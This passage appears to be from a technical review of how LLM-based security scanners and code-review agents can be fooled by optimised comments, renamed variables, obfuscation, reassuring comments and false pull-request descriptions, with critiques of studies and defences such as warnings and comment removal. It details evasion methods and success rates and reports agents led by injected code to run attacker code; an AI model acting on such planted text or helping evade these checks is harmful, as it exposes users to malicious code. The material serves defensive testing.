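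Some of the 44.04% may be noise, because users can't turn down GPT-5-mini's randomness and the team's published check on randomness covers only GPT-4o.

### Random and optimised text

Most of the comment's effect came from the optimised text. A comment filled with random text succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for optimised text of the same length. A tester who tried only random comments would have concluded that the model was fairly robust. The team doesn't report this comparison for the macro or the skipped block. Both also contained reassuring words, so part of their effect may have been ordinary persuasion.

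For renaming, however, optimisation apparently helped little unless the attacker could run it on the target model itself. Random names succeeded 7% to 30% of the time, depending on the model, and names optimised on the smaller model succeeded 1% to 35% of the time. Optimising names on the target model raised the success rate from 27% to 93% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 5% to 85% for CodeAstra. With all five edits optimised on CodeAstra, only 4 of its 3,454 detections survived. A company that builds its scanner on a downloadable model should plan for these higher figures.

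Nobody outside OpenAI can optimise text on GPT-5-mini's weights, so its 55.96% result comes from a weaker attack. Using names optimised on a larger model raised the success rate of renaming only from 10.62% to 13.4%, which is some evidence that GPT-5-mini really is more robust than the other models.

The attack still worked when the team replaced the scanner's detailed instructions with a one-line question. The skipped block succeeded 99.73% of the time and the comment 97.23%. The attack text had been optimised with the old prompt, so an attacker may not need to know what a scanner's prompt contains.

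A cruder comment that imitated the scanner's answer succeeded 55% to 99% of the time without optimisation. Sun and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because the attack exploits the format of the model's output and is a poor measure of how well the model understands code.

### How much detection there was to lose

Complete resistance scores can overstate the importance of a scanner's collapse. CodeAstra couldn't tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones even before the attack. The attack showed that its verdicts are easy to change, but a company relying on them would already have been unprotected.

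The other models were only slightly better. Recall minus the false-positive rate roughly measures how well a model separates vulnerable functions from harmless ones, where 0 means that its flags are uninformative and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o scores 10 points, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 11, Llama 14 and GPT-5-mini 19. StarCoder2's score is unknown because its false-positive rate is unknown. It flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions, but it may have flagged nearly all the harmless ones too.

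If an attacker could choose the best of the five edits for each function, GPT-5-mini's recall would fall from 74% to 41%, which is below its 54% false-positive rate on unedited harmless functions. Determining whether the model would then do worse than chance requires its false-positive rate on harmless functions with the same edits, which the team didn't report.

The paper did report that every harmless function a model had correctly passed still passed after the edits. This isn't surprising, since the edits were designed to produce a "benign" verdict. The informative cases are the 272 harmless functions that GPT-5-mini had wrongly flagged. If the edits also removed 44% of those false alarms, the false-positive rate would fall to about 30%. GPT-5-mini would then flag far fewer functions, both vulnerable and harmless, but would still have about 11 points of discrimination between them.

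*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner of the same name, designed partly to resist edits that leave behaviour unchanged. The scanner traces how data moves through the code and gives the model only the relevant lines. Comments have no effect because they are left out. On one dataset, adding code that never runs cut recall from 95% to 63%. But the false-positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, also fell, from about 75% to 37%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 60% to 62%.

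Another edit had the opposite effect on a different dataset of 40 vulnerable and 40 harmless functions. Moving a function's code into a separate function raised recall from 45% to 67.5%, but false alarms rose from none to 13. Lekssays and colleagues call the scanner robust, which is fair for some of its accuracy scores but not for its individual verdicts. They also describe applying the edits to the extracted slices. If they did, the experiment skipped the step meant to filter out irrelevant code.

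### Obfuscation by the compiler

Compiler-level obfuscation can also make a model flag more functions, both vulnerable and safe. Böke and Torka (2025) tested it in *Digital Camouflage* on 20 vulnerable and 20 safe C functions. They used LLVM, a common compiler framework that translates source code into an intermediate form before producing machine code. An obfuscation tool then rewrote the intermediate form, for example by adding branches that never run and by replacing the normal order of steps with a loop that jumps between them. Each model judged each version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

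| Model | Recall before | Recall after | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 75% | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

Böke and Torka write that obfuscation makes the models mislabel vulnerable functions as benign, but in their figures this is true only of GPT-4o, which missed one more function than it had without obfuscation. The other two models missed fewer. The false-positive rate, however, rose sharply. In the IntelGuard team's tests, GPT-4o had also flagged most of the harmless Python packages that were obfuscated.

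Most of these changes could be due to chance, since there were only 20 functions of each kind. The exception is GPT-4o's rise from 5 false alarms to 15. The paper doesn't report which functions changed verdict, but whichever ones did, McNemar's test gives a *p*-value between 0.002 and 0.041. None of the changes in recall could reach statistical significance.

The models also received the original C source before the intermediate form, so they may have based some verdicts on the readable version. The paper mentions a fresh session for each result, so it is unclear whether the models still had the C source in context. A cleaner test would give the models only the obfuscated code.

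*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) cites earlier work in which obfuscating the code sometimes improved vulnerability detection, depending on how it changed the code's superficial features.

### Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness

As part of their review of AI for code, Wu and colleagues tested six LLMs and UniXcoder, a smaller model they had trained on the same collection of vulnerabilities. For each of C and C++, they took the samples from 100 vulnerable and 100 harmless functions. On unedited code, UniXcoder had an F1 score of about 0.85, while the LLMs scored between 0.61 and 0.66.

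Misleading function names fooled models of both kinds. So did safety checks that didn't fix the flaw, though only 28 functions were suitable for that edit. Giving variables alarming names generally had no effect. Adding a safe call to a risky library function pushed three of the LLMs towards "vulnerable" and the other three towards "benign".

GPT-4o lost an average of 4.4% of its accuracy across the edits, UniXcoder 6.1%, o3 13.2%, Qwen3 14.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 14.9%, Llama 4 18.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that performance on unedited code shows little correlation with robustness. Gemini had the best score of the six LLMs on unedited code and lost the most accuracy, but UniXcoder had the best score overall and lost the second least.

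Seven models are too few to show that clean score and robustness are unrelated, especially when six of them have almost the same clean score. The ranking isn't very reliable either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on C++ rose by 6.7% after the edits, which the team attributes largely to its low accuracy on some of the unedited samples. Still, models with nearly identical clean scores differed more than fourfold in how much accuracy they lost, so a buyer can't use the clean score to predict robustness.

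A robustness score measured on a model alone may not apply to a scanner built on it. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that robustness rankings can change when the same model runs inside a different agent.

### Three defences

Sun and colleagues tried three ways to protect a scanner from their edits.

The first defence removes comments and preprocessor directives, the instructions that C handles before compiling. It completely stopped the edits that used a comment, a macro or a skipped block, but had no effect on those that used renaming or branches that never run.

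It also changed verdicts on unedited code. Llama detected 133 (8.6%) more vulnerable functions. Sun and colleagues count this instability as a drawback, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's recall rose from 22.4% to 23.6% and its false-positive rate fell from 11.0% to 9.6%. A bigger problem is that directives can decide which lines the compiler includes, so a scanner that deletes them may be reading a different program from the one that runs. Processing the directives with the project's real build settings would be safer.

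The second defence makes five copies of each function, randomly renames up to two variables in each, and takes a majority vote. Against optimised names, it lowered the attack's success rate from 43.49% to 34.57% for Llama, from 85.41% to 82.71% for CodeAstra and from 16.27% to 14.63% for StarCoder2. That is a small gain for five times as many model calls. Sun and colleagues conclude that optimised names withstand small random changes. A simpler explanation is that the defence changes at most two randomly chosen names per copy, so many copies still contained the attacker's name. Renaming every variable would remove the attacker's name, but the model would also lose any useful information in the legitimate names.

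Hort and colleagues also tried combining verdicts on edited copies, using the 16 edits that had passed their checks. This didn't improve the accuracy of either vulnerability detector they tested.

The third defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the model further on edited samples. The team did this with Llama, then optimised new text against the retrained model:

| Edit | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
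|---|---|---|
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| Skipped block | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Unused macro | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Branch that never runs | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| Renamed variable | 43.49% | 89.56% |

Training almost eliminated two weaknesses and reduced two others, but renaming became twice as effective. Testing only the comment and the skipped block would therefore have made the defence look successful. Among functions the model detected before editing, the share it still detected under every edit rose from 0.13% to only 3.88%. Recall on unedited code fell from 31.04% to 24.72%. Together, these figures imply that the retrained model flagged about 1% of all 5,000 functions under every edit.

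The retrained model may also have learned to treat the inserted text itself as a sign of a vulnerability, because its training data included edited copies of vulnerable functions, all labelled vulnerable, but apparently no edited copies of harmless ones. Sun and colleagues don't report the model's false-positive rate, so it's unclear whether this happened.

### Results on late-2026 models

All the models in these experiments are now old. Zhu and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as agents that could explore a whole codebase. They wanted to know whether defenders could rewrite software to make its flaws harder for an attacker's AI to find.

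The idea came from earlier results in which an agent sometimes found a vulnerability in one version of a program but missed it in the next, even though the flaw was still there. In one example, a networking library's developers had moved two related function calls into separate files. The agent no longer connected them, followed false leads and ran out of budget.

The team collected 21 common kinds of rewrite from real projects, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and had an AI apply them to other programs. Across the models and rewrites, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, show how the kind of edit matters:

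| Version of the code | Success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Six standard edits, such as renaming and removing comments (average) | 45.0% |
| Realistic rewrites (average) | 36.8% |
| Combined rewrites (lowest result) | 20.0% |

More computation helped only partly. With four times the budget, the agent was still 19.8 points worse on rewritten code than on the originals.

The fall from 63.3% probably overstates the effect of the edits. To save money, the team used only programs whose flaws GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original version. The model's success varies so much between versions that almost any change to a version it had solved would tend to lower the score. Some of the apparent effect of the standard edits, which include simple reformatting, may come from this selection. The selection has less effect on the gap between the standard edits and the realistic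 rewrites, since both started from the same programs.

These figures don't measure a scanner's recall either. The agents had to produce an input that crashed the program, which is harder than judging whether code is vulnerable. In 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, it submitted an input that didn't trigger any vulnerability. It may have identified the vulnerable code in some of those cases, and a scanner would get credit for flagging it.

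The realistic rewrites were also hard to undo. When the team told GPT-5.6 Sol which kind of edit had been made, its success rate recovered by 25.9 points on the standard edits but only 3.5 points on the realistic rewrites. A scanner that tidies up code before analysing it might therefore handle renamed variables well and still miss a theft split across two ordinary-looking files. Testers should include that kind of restructuring, even though it takes more work to check that the code is still harmful.

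## False comments in the code and warnings in the prompt

Comments are the easiest thing for an attacker to change, because they don't affect how the program runs but the scanner's model still processes them. The easiest response is a prompt-level safeguard, which is an instruction in the scanner's prompt to distrust comments. To judge whether this instruction makes a scanner robust, testers need to measure how often false comments make the scanner miss harmful code with and without it, and how it affects verdicts on harmless code. Published studies mostly omit the tests on harmless code.

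The comments in these studies, unlike text optimised by software, make claims that a person could read and believe, for example that a colleague has already checked the code.

### Eight kinds of comment

Thornton wrote 100 vulnerable programs, most of them 15 to 60 lines long, in Python, JavaScript and Java. Each has one known flaw and comes in several versions, with the same code but different comments:

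- no comments
- accurate comments that point out the flaw
- neutral comments that don't mention security
- misleading comments that subtly misdescribe the code
- adversarial comments, which claim that someone has approved the code or that something outside the file makes it safe
- detailed records of an invented security review
- long, accurate comments on harmless lines, with a brief dismissal of the dangerous ones
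- technical arguments that cite real standards in support of a false conclusion

Only the first 30 programs have the last three versions. Five commercial models reviewed the programs with three prompts. The first prompt was a plain request for a security review, the second added a warning to treat all comments as untrusted, and the third prescribed a method for tracing data through the program. Three models with downloadable weights reviewed only the uncommented and adversarial versions, with the plain prompt.

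The main comparison is between those two versions:

| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, adversarial comments | Detections lost | Detections gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
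| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The miss rate changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant by McNemar's test. Thornton concludes that models are surprisingly robust to false comments and that developers should worry more about flaws the models miss even without such comments, such as race conditions, where a program's safety depends on the timing of events.

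The subtler, misleading comments may have worked slightly better than the adversarial ones. All five commercial models detected fewer flaws with misleading comments than with neutral ones, by 1 to 4 points, while DeepSeek Chat did better with adversarial comments than with neutral ones. The drop in all five models could still be chance, since they all reviewed the same programs.

### How much the null result rules out

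Thornton treats a five-point rise in the miss rate as the smallest that matters, but 100 programs are too few to detect one reliably. The usual 95% confidence interval for paired verdicts excludes a five-point rise for only two of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat. For Llama and Sonar Pro, the interval extends to a rise of 10 or 11 points. A tester would need roughly 250 programs to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in a model whose verdicts change as often as Gemini's did, and roughly 700 if they change as often as Llama's.

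The result is more convincing when the five commercial models are combined. In 473 comparisons, adversarial comments removed 14 detections and added 13. The comparisons aren't independent, but these particular comments seem unlikely to have a large average effect.

The evidence on the more elaborate comments is much weaker because the 30 programs that had them were unusually easy. Without comments, the commercial models caught an average of 98% of the flaws in these programs, compared with 90.5% in the other 70. A comment may have less influence when the flaw is obvious. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that claims about who wrote the code affected detection about twice as much for flaws that take reasoning to find as for flaws with a recognisable pattern.

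Thornton's keyword scoring could also have hidden an effect, since a model can get credit for repeating a comment that denies the flaw. Thornton reports how often this happened, 1 answer in 14, only for the three elaborate kinds of comment. A similar rate for the adversarial comments could hide a five-point drop. But the results for accurate comments are some evidence that such repetition was rare. Those comments named the flaw outright, so frequent repetition should have pushed detection close to 100%, yet detection rose by three points at most.

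The benchmark has no harmless programs, so a model that listed a dozen possible flaws in every file would often name the right one and would appear unaffected by false comments.

Perhaps most importantly, Thornton wrote all the comments in advance. In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tests, a single fixed comment hid only 3% to 17% of the flaws that four detectors had caught, while comments revised in response to each detector's explanations hid over 90%. Even the fixed comment's effect may be partly noise, since one detector flagged 105 of the 125 samples without comments in one experiment and 98 in another.

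The models' age probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors used small or old models, but Thornton also tested some small or old models and found no significant effect on them either. Another likely factor is whether the model can check that a comment is true. Thornton's programs are short and mostly self-contained, whereas Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker made claims about things outside the visible code.

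In our date-formatting package, a model can detect that a comment about "usage statistics" is false, because the lines below it read a login token. A false comment claiming that the token goes to the official login service would be harder to detect, because nothing in the file shows who owns the server.

### Does a warning help?

Under Thornton's plain prompt, adversarial comments led the commercial models to miss 14 flaws that they had detected in uncommented code. The number fell to 4 with the warning to distrust comments and to 10 with the prescribed review method. Thornton attributes the 10 misses to the method making models less likely to notice unexpected problems.

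The fall from 14 misses to 4 is probably not due to chance. Thornton doesn't report how many misses occurred under both prompts, but McNemar's test gives a *p*-value between 0.002 and 0.031, depending on the overlap. This treats different models' verdicts on the same program as independent, so it slightly understates the *p*-values. The difference between 14 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

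It is less clear what the warning improved. Since the comments also added 13 detections under the plain prompt, many of the 14 misses may be due to inconsistency between runs. The warning could have made the models more consistent, or more willing to flag any file. Thornton reports that it recovered 43% of the misses on files with adversarial comments, which matches 15 of the 35 misses implied by the detection rates. Only 14 of the 35 were induced, so the warning must have helped with at least one flaw that the comments hadn't hidden.

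Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a very similar warning against an attacker who could revise the comments for up to five rounds. They also tried a longer instruction that told the detector to reach a verdict from the code alone before considering the comments. A third defence made this separation outside the prompt. The detector analysed a copy without comments in a separate call, and then received that analysis along with the commented file. The table shows the conditional attack success rates:

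| Detector | Underlying model | No defence | Warning | Code-first instruction | Separate analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 97.4% | 93.9% | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 96.2% |

The warning more than halved the attack's success against Vul-RAG and made almost no difference to the other three. A test without revisions would have overstated the warning's benefit. Against OpenVul, the warning cut the success rate of the initial comments by about 15 points, but after five rounds of revision the benefit was only 3.5 points.

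The detectors often described the comment as untrusted, and even cited the warning, but then accepted the comment's claim. OpenVul and VulTrial later restated the claim as fact, while Vul-RAG searched the code for evidence that it was true. The warning included instructions for handling the comment but did not remove the claim, which could still influence each later step.

Separate analysis worked better with OpenVul and VulnLLM-R because the comment couldn't affect the first verdict. It barely helped VulTrial, in which several AI agents debate each finding, because later agents could use the comment to overturn that verdict.

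Wu and Nita-Rotaru's most successful defence used another language model to delete any comment whose claims it couldn't verify from the code. False comments got past this filter less than 3% of the time. However, the team tested it on comments developed against the detectors, and an attacker who could adapt to the filter might do considerably better. The filter would also delete honest comments about other files. The attack results don't show how many extra false alarms this would cause, because they cover only vulnerable code.

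### The same warning can help one model and harm another

Shahriar and colleagues put the false claims in the information that accompanies a pull request, not in code comments, but they tested the same type of safeguard. Their general warning told the model to ignore such information. A more specific one listed where the information might appear and pointed out that whoever submitted the code might also have written it. The figures are again conditional attack success rates:

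| Model | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |

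The specific warning worked well for Gemini and GPT-5.2, but the attack still succeeded at least 39% of the time against every open model. Both warnings made the attack more successful against Claude. Its percentages correspond to 52 of 330 flaws hidden without a warning and 81 with the specific one, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The reason for Claude's result is unclear. The warning might have drawn attention to the false claims, or it might have made Claude less willing to flag anything. To tell which, a tester would need to add the warning to prompts for submissions without false claims, but the published comparison covers only submissions that had them.

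### Thornton's four defences

Thornton also tested four defences on four of the commercial models:

| Defence | Detection rate | Reported recovery of earlier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all comments | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |
| Scan with and without comments, then combine the findings | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Add static-analysis findings to the prompt as hints | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |
| Use rules to spot suspicious comments, then warn the model | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |

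The recovery figures are unreliable. They are supposed to show how many flaws each defence caught out of the 57 that the undefended models missed. But Thornton's own detection table implies only 27 misses for these models: 6 for Claude, 7 for DeepSeek Chat, 8 for GPT-5.2 and 6 for Sonar Pro.

The 57 missed flaws used to score recovery may have come from the wrong row of results. The defence rates fit about 290 trials per model, and with that many trials, the defence that spots suspicious comments would have missed 9, 21, 9 and 18 flaws, a total of 57. If these are the same 57, that defence's recovery score is zero by definition, because it is being scored only on flaws it missed. Thornton's conclusion that warning about suspicious comments can't recover any of the misses would then have no support.

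The detection rates are also hard to compare with the undefended ones, which came from only 75 to 100 trials per model. The 290 trials could consist of two kinds of comment tested on all 100 programs and three kinds tested on the 30 easy ones. With that mix, Claude, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek Chat would have averaged about 94% without any defence, so part of the apparent improvement may come from easier programs.

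Static-analysis hints gave the best detection rate, but the test favoured them. Thornton had confirmed that static-analysis tools could detect every flaw, so a correct hint was always available. On real code, such tools miss some flaws and flag a lot of harmless code. Keyword scoring may also have helped, because the hint names the flaw and a model could get credit for repeating it.

A hint can also make a model flag more code without making it better at finding flaws. Shahriar and colleagues told models that an automated analysis had marked the code either "vulnerable" or "safe". Compared with the "safe" label, the "vulnerable" label raised the share of vulnerable functions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged by 28 percentage points, but it also raised the share of harmless functions flagged by 32 points. For GPT-5.2, it lowered both shares by about 10 points. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper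 on how LLM auditors defer to static-analysis evidence, also cites research in which correct verdicts often came with fabricated or unverifiable reasoning. A test of hints therefore needs wrong hints, harmless code and a check on the model's explanation.

Removing comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, and Thornton advises against it for that reason. But the model also scored 89% on the original uncommented files, so the drop is roughly what removing comments should produce. It erased only the four-point gain that had come with the adversarial comments, and that gain wasn't statistically significant. Removing comments could still lower detection on real code, where accurate comments may help the model understand the program.

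Scanning both versions and combining the findings avoids that problem, since a false comment can't affect the scan of the version without it. This costs twice as much as a single scan, and it can increase false alarms but not reduce them, because a file is flagged if either scan flags it. Thornton recommends it for critical code, such as code that handles logins or payments.

### A warning as a cheap extra layer

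A model instructed to ignore comments may still rely on them, even if its output says it will ignore them. Removing the comments before the scan gives a firmer guarantee, though only for the text removed.

There's still a good case for including a warning. It adds almost nothing to the cost of a scan, it reduced induced misses in Thornton's test, and it greatly reduced the attack's success against Vul-RAG, GPT-5.2 and Gemini. It may also stop attackers who copy a standard trick without revising it. But given what happened with Claude, a team should check that the warning helps its own scanner, and it shouldn't drop other checks because of the warning.

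Where possible, the scanner should also keep unverified claims away from the model. This can work for information outside the code too. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that removing pull-request metadata, along with other debiasing measures, could recover all the relevant missed detections.

### Anthropic's stated limits and Checkmarx's test

Anthropic doesn't claim that instructions make its scanners safe against attackers. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* describes a plugin that treats everything in a repository, including comments, as material to review, not instructions, but says this "isn't a defense against a hostile repository". The plugin is meant for code its users control, and Anthropic recommends sandboxing the whole session before scanning any other code.

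Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* covers the simpler review command and the pull request reviewer, and advises using both alongside manual review and existing security practices. Anthropic's *How we approach security* lists protections against prompt injection, such as asking for permission before sensitive operations, but warns that no system is completely immune.

Checkmarx, which sells competing scanners, tested the review command. Its report is undated but calls the feature recent, and Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025) announced the feature in August 2025. The results therefore probably don't describe current models. The report describes individual cases and doesn't give success rates or the number of failed attempts.

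Anthropic's reviewer did well in some of the cases. It quickly found simple flaws and a malicious payload hidden in a settings file. It also detected that a website deleted a user's comment before checking whether the requester owned it, a type of error that traditional static analysis often misses.

The reviewer suspected that an attacker could run commands through a query in code that used pandas, a data-analysis library, so it wrote a test. The test tried a simpler attack than the one in the code, and when that failed, the reviewer dismissed the flaw as a false positive. Nobody had tried to deceive the reviewer, so this miss was not a case of evasion.

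The case with the reassuring comment seems to have gone wrong at a similar stage. The reviewer's summary lists the dangerous commands and suspicious packages, then dismisses them all as false positives from test code. Anthropic's newer plugin has separate agents verify every finding before it appears in the report. This should reduce false alarms, but it also means a false comment can work by misleading either the agent that looks for flaws or the one that checks them. A tester should therefore record whether the scanner missed the harmful code or detected it and later dropped the finding.

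In one case that Checkmarx also counts as a bypass, the reviewer assembled code from several files and ran it. This is a serious safety problem, but Checkmarx doesn't report the reviewer's final verdict on the code, so we can learn little about detection from this case.

Checkmarx concludes that a security programme can't rely on AI reviews alone, which is close to Anthropic's advice. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes prompt injections spread across a library's source code that led OpenAI's Codex, and versions of Claude Code newer than the 2025 one, to run an attacker's code while assessing the library.

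### What a robustness claim would need

To show that a warning protects a scanner, testers can run the same copies of each sample with and without it. Suppose a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless packages gives these invented results:

| Copy | Flagged without the warning | Flagged with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, neutral comment | 180 | 190 |
| Harmful, reassuring comment | 140 | 170 |
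| Harmless, same reassuring comment | 4 | 24 |

The warning raises detection of the disguised packages from 140 to 170. But it also raises detection with the neutral comment by 10, so only 20 of the 30 extra detections reflect greater resistance to the false claim. The harmless copies show that the false-positive rate also rises, from 2% to 12%, which a test on malicious packages alone would miss. If one package in 1,000 is malicious and every attacker uses the comment, precision falls from about 3.4% to 0.7%.

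As in other evasion tests, testers should pair verdicts by sample and scan each copy several times. Anthropic notes that two scans of the same code with its plugin can produce different findings.

The attacker should then get a fresh set of attempts against the scanner with the warning in place, knowing the warning's exact wording.

Testers should repeat these tests whenever the model changes. Anthropic's pull request reviewer lets users switch models with a single setting and keep the same prompt. In Shahriar and colleagues' test, the specific warning cut the attack's success by almost three-quarters against GPT-5.2 but raised it by more than half against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team that switched from GPT-5.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the warning could make its scanner easier to fool.

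## Misleading pull-request descriptions

Whoever submits a pull request also writes its title and description, and can use them to give a false reason for a harmful change. In our date-formatting package, the description might present the lines that steal the login token as a logging update that the team has already approved. If a scanner approves the change, it may have failed to detect that the code sends the token out, or it may have detected this and accepted the explanation. A more capable model might fix the first problem, but the second calls for a scanner that relies less on the submitter's description.

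### One change, fifteen stories

A tester can separate these failures by submitting the same code several times with different descriptions. The version with a plain description shows whether the scanner can recognise the flaw at all, as the neutral copy of a sample does when paired with an evasive one.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from 150 published security fixes in open-source projects. The fixes cover the top ten categories on a 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Each pull request starts from the project as it stood just after a fix and reverses that fix, restoring the original flaw. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the titles and descriptions but not the harmful code. They described each change in 15 styles, which made 2,250 pull requests.

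The styles fall into four groups:

| What the story relies on | Kinds of description |
|---|---|
| The change itself | Routine build or test maintenance; tidying that leaves behaviour unchanged; a short, bland note; tests that supposedly cover the change |
| The rest of the repository | The deleted check was redundant; the change fixes a bug; the change improves security |
| Something outside the repository | Expert guidance; a finished security analysis; compatibility with other software; an earlier approval |
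| The reviewer's attention or sympathy | Dense jargon; authorship by an AI agent; an emergency; a long list of harmless edits |

Eight AI review agents then examined the pull requests on an isolated copy of a code-hosting site. They could read the changed files, search the rest of the code and look at earlier commits. But the team had merged the project's history so that the agents couldn't find the flaw by comparing versions. Each agent had to approve or reject the change.

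The refusal rate is the share of malicious pull requests that an agent rejects. "Refusal" here means rejecting the change, not declining to answer. The security-reason rate counts only rejections whose explanation identifies the security problem. Another language model grades the explanations, with some manual checks. The definition doesn't specify whether this rate is a share of all malicious pull requests or only of the rejected ones, so subtracting one rate from the other could be misleading.

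### Results by model and weakness

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best, followed by GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. All three rejected about 70% or more of the pull requests, whatever kind of description was attached. The other five models (Grok Code Fast, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had rejection rates about 20 percentage points lower on average. The top two models date from April 2026, so current models may do better.

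SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database query, was the easiest weakness to catch. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had security-reason rates above 80% for both SQL injection and code injection. Their rates were only 30% and 20%, respectively, for use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Every agent except GPT-5.5 had a rate below 50% for out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory.

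The low rates for memory errors are partly due to strict grading. Agents often described the bug correctly, for example by pointing out that the change removed a bounds check, but didn't explain how an attacker could exploit it. This makes no difference at an automatic gate. The comparison between weakness categories is also less certain than it may appear, because the 1,062 scored pull requests include an average of only 15 distinct code changes per category.

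### Claims the agent can and can't check

Claims of earlier approval or of compatibility with other software worked best on the weaker agents, which refused fewer than 35% of these pull requests. When the description claimed that the change improved security, even these agents rejected at least about half of the pull requests.

Melo and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the agent could check the description's claims. If a description claims that new tests cover the change, the agent can look for them in the list of changed files. GPT-5.4-nano often rejected such pull requests because the tests were missing. It also compared the description with the list of files about three times as often when the description listed many harmless edits as when it contained a finished security analysis. But an agent cannot tell from the code whether a manager approved the change last month.

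In one example, GLM-5 rejected a change for "removing critical security features under false pretenses". When the description presented the same code as already approved, GLM-5 accepted it and wrote that it "correctly implements the cleanup".

Claiming prior approval was the most effective false story against GLM-5. The team reports that the agent rejected over 80% of the changes it had accepted under this story when they came with other descriptions. This is weaker evidence of the story's effect than it seems, because GLM-5 rejects most pull requests whatever the description. Even if its verdicts were random, it would reject most of those changes on another try. The team ran each case only once, so we can't tell how much of the 80% comes from inconsistent verdicts. The lower refusal rate under prior approval and the reviews that repeat the false story are better evidence that the story mattered.

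How easily an agent can check a false description doesn't fully explain how well it works. Claims of a bug fix and of a security improvement both have to be checked against the rest of the repository, yet false bug fixes were among the most effective stories and false security improvements among the least. Melo and colleagues suggest that a claimed improvement is unconvincing when the change visibly removes a protection. Appeals to an emergency give the agent little to check, and their effect varied widely. Grok Code Fast rejected 10% of these pull requests, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%.

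The test environment may also have made false claims of approval harder to detect than they would be at a real company. The agents could list recent pull requests, but in a newly built repository even a genuine reference to an old review would probably have no matching record. A real project keeps those records, so its scanner could look them up.

Making more tool calls did not guarantee a better verdict. DeepSeek V4-Flash made the most in a typical review but was still among the weaker agents, while Claude Opus 4.7 made about as many as some of the weakest. Claude also pointed out the deception in about a quarter of its reviews, compared with fewer than 1% for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 rejected nearly as many of the changes.

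### How the benchmark's design affects the scores

To save money and focus on difficult cases, the team first had two inexpensive agents, based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, review all 2,250 pull requests. It kept only the 1,062 that at least one agent approved. Both models are also among the eight that the team scored.

The filtering makes those two agents look worse than they are. Each retained pull request had fooled at least one of them, so their refusal rates on the retained set in the filtering run can't add up to more than 100%. If one of them rejected 35% of the retained pull requests (372), it would have rejected 69% of the full set (1,560 of 2,250). The filtering can't fully explain the gap between strong and weak agents, though, because DeepSeek, Kimi and Grok had no part in it and also scored poorly.

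The filter also weakens the comparison between stories. It removed individual pull requests rather than all 15 versions of a change, so each story's average covers a different mix of code. Pull requests claiming prior approval passed most often, while most of those presented as tidying were removed. The tidying pull requests that remained had fooled a baseline agent despite a weak story, so their flaws may be unusually hard to see. The published averages probably understate how much the stories differ. Keeping all 15 versions of any change that passed the filter would have avoided this problem.

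With an average of 71 pull requests per story, a refusal rate of 35% has a Wilson interval of about 25% to 47%. Small differences between stories could therefore easily be due to chance.

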